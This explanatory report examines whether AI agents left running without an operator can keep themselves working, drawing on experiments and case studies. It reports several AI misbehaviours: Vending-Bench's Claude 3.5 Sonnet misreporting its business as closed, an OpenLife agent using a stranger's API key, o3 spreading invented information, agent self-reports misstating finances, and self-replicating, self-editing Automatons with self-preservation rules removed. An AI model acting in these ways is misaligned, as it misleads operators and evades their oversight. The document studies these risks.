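### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

All these formulas treat a failure as a single event. Errors would build up faster if one mistake made the next more likely, as Sinha and colleagues found in some models.

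In one experiment, researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the ordinary-sized ones, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on.

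To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse they did, which the length of the conversation alone would not explain. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of mistakes tends to continue with more mistakes. Larger models coped better with length but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

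Models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem. The Qwen3 reasoning models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier conversation helped models without this training, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Nearly all the models an agent would use today reason before they answer, so this kind of self-conditioning is probably a smaller danger than it was in 2025.

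This result is only partly reassuring, because the experiment counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even when that total is wrong. A reasoning model with an entirely wrong history can therefore score perfectly in every later turn and still end with the wrong total. Reasoning stopped the model from making new mistakes but did not correct the old one. Likewise, an agent that reads a false statement in its saved notes can reason from it flawlessly and still carry the error forward.

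*Vending-Bench* (2025) shows how errors can add up over a longer run, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock competently and identified that sales were higher at weekends. In its shortest run, the same model was unable to stock the machine. It searched for a support team that did not exist, sent emails about an imminent "critical business failure", and finally announced that the business had closed. The simulation had no option to close the business and kept charging fees. The model treated the business as closed and reported the fees as unauthorised.

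A single run of a 2024 model is weak evidence of how often this happens now, but it shows how one error can lead to another. An ordinary stocking problem led to a false belief, and the model then interpreted correct information about the fees to fit that belief. Checking the business's actual status would have exposed the mistake, but the agent had no routine for doing so.

Newer benchmarks test longer and larger operations. *AutoVend* (2026), which has agents run vending machines at several sites, reports that Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year and that others cover online shops and a supermarket. It also notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward. A bad order in March can leave too little money for a good one in April. Errors carry over less in the procurement agent's daily work, because a wrong summary on Monday does not change the notices that arrive on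 Tuesday.

### Many short tasks instead of one long one

The main argument that errors need not end an abandoned agent is that maintenance consists mostly of waiting between short, separate tasks. In one long chain of reasoning, any mistake can spoil the steps that follow. A maintenance agent may repair a field name in March and face its next forced change in August, and the harness starts a fresh conversation every morning in between. METR similarly describes solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task.

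Separating the tasks allows something to check the result after each repair, discard a bad attempt and start again from a good state. Separation alone does not eliminate pⁿ, because the agent still has to get through all twelve repairs. In Zhao's experiment, the second half of the long chain became about as easy as a short chain when the model received it as a new task with the correct intermediate value. That worked because the experimenter knew the correct value. SWE-Milestone's agents worked on one milestone after another with no guarantee that the code they started from was correct, and their regressions accumulated.

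The value of checking can be worked out. Suppose that each attempt produces a good repair with probability a, and a bad repair that nevertheless passes the tests with probability m. In all other cases the tests catch the bad repair, and the agent rolls back and tries again. If the attempts are independent and the agent continues until something passes, the chance that it ends up with a good repair is a / (a + m). The chance that all n repairs are good is

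(a / (a + m))ⁿ

The table gives this chance for twelve repairs.

| Attempts that produce a good repair | No tests | Tests catch 90% of bad repairs | Tests catch 99% of bad repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.02% | 32% | 89% |
| 90% | 28% | 88% | 99% |

An agent that fails at half its attempts but has excellent tests does about as well as one that fails at a tenth of them and has fairly good tests. Writing better tests would be the operator's most useful preparation before leaving, since the operator cannot make the model more capable.

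The independence assumption overstates the agent's reliability, because repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If the agent cannot repair a fault but keeps retrying until the tests pass, it will eventually accept a bad repair if the tests allow one. A limit on the number of attempts would prevent this, and the agent could then leave the fault alone and keep the rest of the program running. If the closing-date field were renamed, the program could still publish summaries without those dates, but it would have to stop if its model were retired.

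Tests written by the agent itself are unlikely to catch 99% of bad repairs. One tool for generating tests caught at most 30.3% of the breaking upgrades in a Java collection. Catching bad repairs is a different job, but if an agent's tests caught the same share of them, an agent that fails half its attempts would have only a 0.2% chance of making twelve good repairs in a row. According to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. Designing such evaluations takes far more originality than writing a check on closing dates, but both require the designer to think of ways a result could look right and be wrong.

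### What tests, restarts and rollback miss

A restart clears the conversation but keeps whatever the agent has saved. Suppose the procurement service is down one Monday, and the agent writes in its notes that no notices appear on Mondays. Every later session begins by reading that note, so the agent stops checking on Mondays and never sees the notices that would prove it wrong. Its tests still pass because the summaries it does publish are correct. Rolling back the notes along with the code would help only if something had revealed the mistake.

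An agent can limit this damage by recording when and why it wrote each note and by deleting notes it has not confirmed for some months. It can also keep as little memory as possible. The procurement agent, for example, needs its code, its settings and a list of the notices it has already published, and it can rebuild that list from its website.

Lost credentials are simpler and more often fatal. If the provider cancels a key, retries fail and rollback restores the same cancelled key. The agent can also lose a key through its own actions, for instance by requesting a new key, which cancels the old one, and then crashing before it saves the new one. Its backup then contains only the cancelled key. Actions that change an outside account therefore need their own precautions, such as saving and testing the new key before cancelling the old one.

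The risk of losing a credential that cannot be replaced grows with time rather than with the number of repairs. If an agent had a 10% chance each year of such a loss, it would have a 59% chance of keeping all its credentials for five years. If it also had an 89% chance of getting through its repairs, its overall chance of survival would be 52%. The 10% is an assumption, but the two chances multiply whatever the true rate is. Better repairs cannot make up for a lost credential, but a second account with another provider could.

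Faults that no test covers do not stop the agent. If the service moves small bridge contracts to a separate list, the agent goes on publishing well-formed summaries that omit those contracts. The formula treats this as a bad repair that passes, and counts it as the end of a successful run, yet the program still starts every morning, calls its model and spends its money. Survival can therefore mean either working correctly or continuing to run, and the formulas give different results for each. Over several years, such faults could accumulate until the procurement agent is useless to anyone who reads its website, without affecting how long it runs.

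## What has happened to agents left running for weeks or months?

By late 2026 several people had published reports on agents they had kept running for weeks or months. The first thing to stop these agents was usually an empty account or a person's decision. Most of the runs were too short to include a model retirement, so they can't confirm the survival formulas.

### Six agents that had to pay for themselves

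*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, with no task except to keep themselves going. The agents sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro, and one called me used GPT-5.4. The sixth, nyx, used Gemma 4 26B, a model small enough to run locally.

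The harness, a modified version of OpenClaw, started each agent on a schedule and gave it files in which its earlier sessions had described who it was and how it should act. Other processes sorted the agent's memories, suggested things to do, and wrote missing scripts. They asked a person for anything they could not build. The harness deducted the cost of every model call from the agent's budget, and the agent would stop if the budget ran out.

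Each of the six agents began with $600, and all ran out of money before earning enough to continue. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. None therefore reached Level 2 of self-sovereignty, at which revenue covers costs.

Near the end, an agent earned money outside the researchers' tasks for the first time. Around day 79, sami collected 20 of its essays into a short book and put it on sale. A stranger bought a copy on day 85 for $5, a third of one day's allowance, and sami noticed the sale about a day later.

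*79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife on sami's own blog, gives different figures, with a budget of $30 a day and one $50 contract in the second week. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times $30, so it looks like it was calculated from the daily budget, not recorded from actual costs. An agent's statements about its own finances are weak evidence, even when it has no obvious reason to mislead.

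According to the post, the income stopped because one publishing site banned the agent, another suspended it, a third limited how often it could post, one job market rejected all its bids, and another never produced any work. Masumori and colleagues describe a similar pattern. They attribute it partly to phone checks, CAPTCHAs and sign-up forms designed for human users, and partly to their own harness, which at first was not good enough at sustained, self-directed work.

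Lack of income would be less of a problem for the procurement agent because it works only once a day. Using the leading open model through a host would cost it 60 cents a day, so $600 would pay for about 1,000 days of model calls, not including server costs.

### How much did the OpenLife agents maintain themselves?

People maintained the agents during their twelve weeks of operation, repairing failures and making changes that the agents asked for. People also created the agents' accounts. A seventh agent, kei, applied changes to code and settings under human oversight. Masumori and colleagues added tools, sensors and background processes throughout the run and do not report how many failures people repaired, so it is unclear how long the agents would have lasted alone.

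Early on, the harness woke the first agent every five minutes, including overnight. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The agent wrote about having to reconstruct itself from its predecessor's diary each time, but the researchers had to lengthen the interval because the harness did not yet let agents change that setting.

Masumori and colleagues conclude from the whole run that a model is good at solving a problem it is given as a task, but markedly worse at finding and solving the problems that threaten its own persistence. This is their judgement of six agents and they did not measure the difference, but it fits the repair benchmarks, in which agents did much better when the instructions named the fault than when they had to watch for one.

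They suggest separating the two jobs, with an upper layer that sets goals and gives concrete tasks to the model below it. For maintenance, ordinary code could be part of that upper layer. The weekly script that finds the word "Deprecated" beside the procurement agent's model is a small example, since the agent then receives a task with a date and doesn't have to think to check.

A change to the agents' instructions makes the conclusion less certain. OpenClaw's default system prompt, the standing text that a harness gives a model before any other input, described the agent as a personal assistant that had no independent goals and should "not pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". The researchers removed this in late April, about five weeks into the run, and instead told the agents that they were artificial life living in the real world. They also relabelled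 the speakers in the agents' records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other".

For most of the time before the allowance began, the agents had instructions not to do what the experiment was testing. They may have done poorly at supporting themselves in those weeks partly because they followed those instructions. After the change, the agents started many more activities without a message from anyone, but they still didn't support themselves. By then the allowance had also removed most of the pressure to do so.

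Around the same time, the researchers also merged each agent's separate conversations into one record, and they later reworked the information that reached the model. The agents could also find out from the internet that they were part of an artificial-life experiment, and several discussed the research. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new prompt from behaviour that would have emerged anyway, and they call the project a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment.

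The run also exposed a danger unrelated to decay. A stranger emailed liv an API key, and the agent used it in a command without confirming who the stranger was. This did no serious harm, and the agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact. An abandoned agent that reads text from strangers could make the same mistake with nobody there to notice.

### Conway Automaton

OpenLife's agents depended on researchers by design, whereas Conway Research's *Automaton*, a public program that attracted attention in February 2026, is for agents that are supposed to run without human help. When first started, an automaton creates a cryptocurrency wallet, uses it to obtain an API key, and begins following its creator's initial instruction. It then repeats a cycle in which it reads its balance and history, decides what to do, calls tools and observes the results. A separate scheduled process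 checks its health and funds, even while the main cycle sleeps.

Its behaviour depends on its balance:

| Tier | What the automaton does |
| --- | --- |
| Normal | Uses a leading model and checks its schedule often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Calls the model as little as possible and looks for any income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

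An automaton can edit its own source code and install tools while it runs. The program logs every change and keeps earlier versions in Git, a system for tracking code. It also limits how often the automaton can modify itself and blocks all edits to a few files, including three basic laws. If the automaton does well, it can rent another machine, fund a new wallet and start a copy of itself.

These features cover much of the maintenance cycle, and switching to a cheaper model gives the automatons practice at changing models. But a falling balance triggers the switch, and the four tiers don't address a model being retired while the balance is sufficient. The automatons also rely on Conway Cloud, the project's own service, for both servers and model access. This saves them from opening several accounts but leaves them exposed if that service closes or changes.

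None of this shows that an automaton has lasted. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises a 19 February interview in which the project's creator said that thousands of agents were already running and upgrading themselves. According to the summary, they used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes. This claim comes from the person promoting the project, and it suggests high spending more than long operation.

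Another account comes from an agent on Conway Cloud that calls itself Fortune Cat. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, by Tiphis, describes more than 230 hours of operation (about ten days), with $7.61 left. The agent had started 371 helper agents, all of which were dead. It lists ways of earning that it says "actually work" but gives no income figures for any of them. Even if every detail is true, ten days is too short to learn much about decay.

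Public registrations are almost no guide to how many Automatons are still running, because registering costs little and the record stays on the blockchain after an agent stops. Automatons register on a blockchain called Base, using a standard, ERC-8004, that many other projects also use. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 50,985 agents registered on Base by 13 May 2026. Only 15% had a valid registration file and at least one live address where others could reach them, and 37% had no link to a file. The other 85% may still be running, since an agent can run without a public address.

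### What the recorded deaths have in common

build or die's *The Graveyard* is a rare list of agents that did stop. The company lets customers deploy agents with a deposit, and its site shows 66 dead ones with a short epitaph for each. The first page covers 20 agents that died between late February and mid-May 2026. The site gives "budget exhausted" as the cause for six and "user killed" for five, and no cause for the other nine. They had run for between 5 and 950 cycles, each cycle being one waking of the agent.

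The list is a form of advertising, and the epitaphs read as if the agents wrote them, so the details deserve little trust. But several epitaphs describe a malfunction before the money ran out. One agent kept running a final test of a service that already worked. Another says that neither its tool calls nor its next approach executed. The agent "spainer", listed as having exhausted its budget, describes a loop of actions that it recognised too late.

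If such accounts are accurate, a shutdown recorded as "budget exhausted" can have a fault as its underlying cause. A stuck agent still pays for every model call, so it eventually runs out of money, and only the lack of money is recorded. The same would happen to the procurement agent if it kept retrying, every few minutes, a repair that could not work. A daily spending limit in ordinary code would keep it running longer but would not fix the fault.

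None of the 20 entries lists a changed library, a lost key or a retired model as a cause of failure. This is weak evidence that such changes are harmless, because most of the agents stopped running too soon to encounter them.

### Fleets that maintain code for a person

The best real-world evidence of agents doing maintenance comes from programmers who use them on their own projects. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a small computer without a screen that starts a Claude Code session five times a day. That is about 750 sessions over five months, if every session ran.

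Each session begins with a coordinating agent that handles work in a fixed order: projects whose main version fails its tests, proposed changes that fail theirs, Holloran's comments on earlier changes, open requests, and finally ideas for improvements. For each task, the coordinator starts a worker with a new copy of the project. The worker edits the code, runs the checks and sends the result to a separate model process, which receives only the changed lines, not the worker's reasoning. The worker must fix the issues this reviewer reports until it reports none.

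In this way the agents repaired failing builds and brought dependencies up to date, which is much of the maintenance the procurement agent would need. In one session in November they proposed 36 changes, and Holloran merged 33 within a few hours. Holloran picked that session because it had so many changes, so the proportion merged may not be typical, and it does not measure how many of the merged changes later caused trouble.

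Holloran still had to:

- review every change and merge it, because the agents' account could not approve or merge anything
- write requests for new features
- make decisions that the coordinator had put in a file of questions
- change settings that only the owner could change

The first job, merging changes, might be the easiest to automate. Merging 33 changes in a few hours leaves only minutes for each, so the other model process had probably done most of the checking. An agent without an owner would find it harder to replace the owner's decisions and settings. The coordinator is instructed never to guess at a decision that belongs to Holloran, so any work that depends on one is held until Holloran makes it, and in an abandoned fleet that work would never resume.

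Holloran writes that most of the trouble involved logins that failed silently, runs that ended with a success code, Git hanging on a computer with no screen, and agents interfering with one another, and had little to do with prompts. Making the projects private used up a month's allowance of automated testing in 11 days. These faults lay in the system around the agents, which an abandoned agent would have to repair itself.

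The coordinator also wrote a note after each instructive failure, and after five months it had 98. Some of these correct mistaken earlier notes, including two rules about when a failed test could be ignored. Holloran's fleet had test results and a human reviewer that could reveal a bad note, but the procurement agent would have had neither for its note about Mondays.

Blake (2026), in *What I Learned Letting AI Agents Run My Side Project for a Month*, reports a similar division of work. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for a hobby project and a Codex agent reviewed it, while Blake wrote the tasks and read every change before it was merged. The agents were good at chores such as dependency upgrades and consistent renaming. They often mishandled time zones, empty results and lost network connections, but their code still passed the tests they had written. Such cases are rare on any one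 day, but an agent that runs for years will encounter them.

Blake also noticed that the agents kept adding helpers and options. Each change was reasonable alone, but together they made the program heavier, similar to what happened in the codebase benchmarks. To limit this, Blake asked for the smallest possible change in nearly every task. The procurement agent's operator could leave the same request as a standing instruction.

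*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) covers an even longer period, eight months of work on one simulation program, almost all of it done through Claude Code. In the last two months, the agent's conversation was interrupted or condensed 90 times, and the agent had to resume work from saved memory. The agent runs much of the memory system, including refreshing outdated material and tracing faults in the scripts that connect the system to Claude Code. This is closer to self-maintenance than repairing somebody else's project, but a person sets the direction and approves the changes. The people and the agent that built the system also wrote the account, which discloses this.

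### Outages, idling and businesses

Agents can recover from many temporary failures without human help. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran on 19 of 23 days for a single operator. Its model timed out 714 times, about 38 times per day of operation, and several of its helper agents crashed. Supervising code handled all of these failures without help from a person or a language model.

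The agent's contribution was to diagnose faults. It noticed that its summary statistics disagreed with its detailed records and wrote a report that matched the bug. It also found that a helper agent could send messages that looked as if they came from the operator. This fault was real, and Springdrift no longer has the tool that caused it. Brady chose these episodes as illustrations from 98 log entries that mentioned diagnosis, and did not check how often the agent's diagnoses were wrong. The episodes show that an agent can find faults in its own harness, but not that it does so reliably.

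In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers let coding agents do as they liked for tens of hours. After a few hours the agents became less active and often fell into idle loops, even though the harness condensed old parts of the conversation. Restarting the session every hour helped, with a warning five minutes beforehand so that the agent could save its notes. The harness also had to reply automatically whenever the agent said it was finished. Ordinary code can handle both the restarts and the replies, and the procurement agent avoids most of the problem by starting a new session each morning.

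Some of the longest runs are at small businesses set up by Andon Labs, which tests agents in commercial work. Fortune (2026) reports on a vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office that an agent had run for about a year. Co-founder Lukas Petersson said that after six months it was doing so well that it had become boring. Petersson has an interest in the result, but a year of trading would be a large improvement on the simulated vending agent that decided its business had closed. However, running a shop is a different task from repairing the software that the agent runs on.

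Andon Labs had less success with radio. Barrett Media (2026) reports that Andon Labs gave each of four models $20 and a radio station to run at a profit. In about six months, the four stations together took in a few hundred dollars. Even $400 would be about 55 cents per station per day. The agents also failed to keep their programming consistent, and the one using Claude spent its budget on protest songs and tried to resign on air.

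In the public experiment AI Village, people decided which agents continued. Over nine months it hosted 19 models, first for two hours each weekday and later for four, and the staff set a new goal every one to four weeks. They removed Grok 4 because it could not work out how to call the tools. An abandoned agent that switched to a model with that problem would be stuck unless its harness could switch back. The staff also removed o3, after it had spread invented information for months. Nothing in o3's own operation had stopped it, so it could have continued if the staff had not removed it.

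### Has any agent survived a model retirement alone?

The table lists how long each run lasted, what the agents repaired without human help, and how the run ended. "None known" means the published account gives no clear example.

| Run | Length | Repairs without a person | What people did | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masumori and colleagues: six OpenLife agents | About 12 weeks | Some missing scripts; none known in the harness | Opened accounts, repaired failures, changed code, paid an allowance | Still running in mid-June 2026 |
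| Tiphis: one agent on Conway Cloud | About 10 days | None known | Unknown | Still running with $7.61 |
| build or die: 20 agents | 5 to 950 cycles | None known | Paid deposits and stopped five agents | No money, or stopped by the user, where the site gives a cause |
| Holloran: fleet for eight projects | 5 months | Prepared repairs to builds and upgrades, but could not merge them | Reviewed, merged, decided, changed settings | Still running in December 2026 |
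| Blake: one hobby project | 1 month | Prepared upgrades and bug fixes | Wrote tasks and read every change | No failure reported |
| *Memory as Infrastructure*: one program | 8 months | Traced faults in its memory tools, under review | Set direction and approved changes | Still in use |
| Brady: Springdrift | 23 days | Recovered from 714 timeouts through ordinary code | Operated and developed it | Unknown |
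| Fortune: office vending machine | About a year | None known | Set it up and followed its progress | Still running in June 2026 |
| Barrett Media: four radio stations | About 6 months | None known | Supplied the starting money and the goal | Unknown |
| AI Village: 19 models | 9 months, part-time | None known | Set goals and removed agents | Staff removed some agents |

None of these runs shows an agent that kept working through a model retirement without help, or after its operator stopped paying attention. Most were much shorter than the 12 to 17 months that a model typically stays in service. The year-long vending machine run may well have included a change of model, but Andon Labs was still following the project and could have made the change itself. Systems designed to run for a long time have often had only brief public tests, such as the Wactorz demonstration by Kasnesis and colleagues,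 which lasted under four minutes.

In the closest documented case, a person changed the agent's model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes Enoch, software that keeps an agent's identity, memory and code in files separate from the model and harness. In September 2026, Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. The agent kept its identity, memory, code version and the records of 22 earlier tasks.

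The procedure first stops new work and blocks the old copy of the agent, so that two copies cannot act at once. The software then saves the agent's state, checks that the new system can use it, connects the new model and accounts, loads the state and tests the result before work resumes. In a further series, an agent moved between Codex and another system, Muse, and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt. The tasks were simple arithmetic, and an operator passed messages between the systems.

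Zhao and Zhao state that their results do not establish that an agent behaves the same after a move to a new model, or that such moves are reliable without supervision. In their experiments, the old model was still available and the operator had access to the new one. The experiments do show that an agent can lose its model without losing everything it had stored.

Published accounts probably under-report abandoned agents. Almost every long run in the table has an operator who cared enough to write about it, or a company with something to promote. The person most likely to describe an agent is its operator, and the operator of an abandoned agent is no longer watching it. A forgotten agent could already have kept running after its model was retired, because its operator had set up a list of fallback models or used a model name that redirects to a newer version. Such cases would be hard to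 find, and they would show the operator's good preparation more than the agent's skill at repair.

Researchers could simulate a model's retirement instead of waiting for a real one. They could give an agent a funded account, publish a deprecation notice where the agent might find it, block its model on the stated date, and leave it alone for a month.
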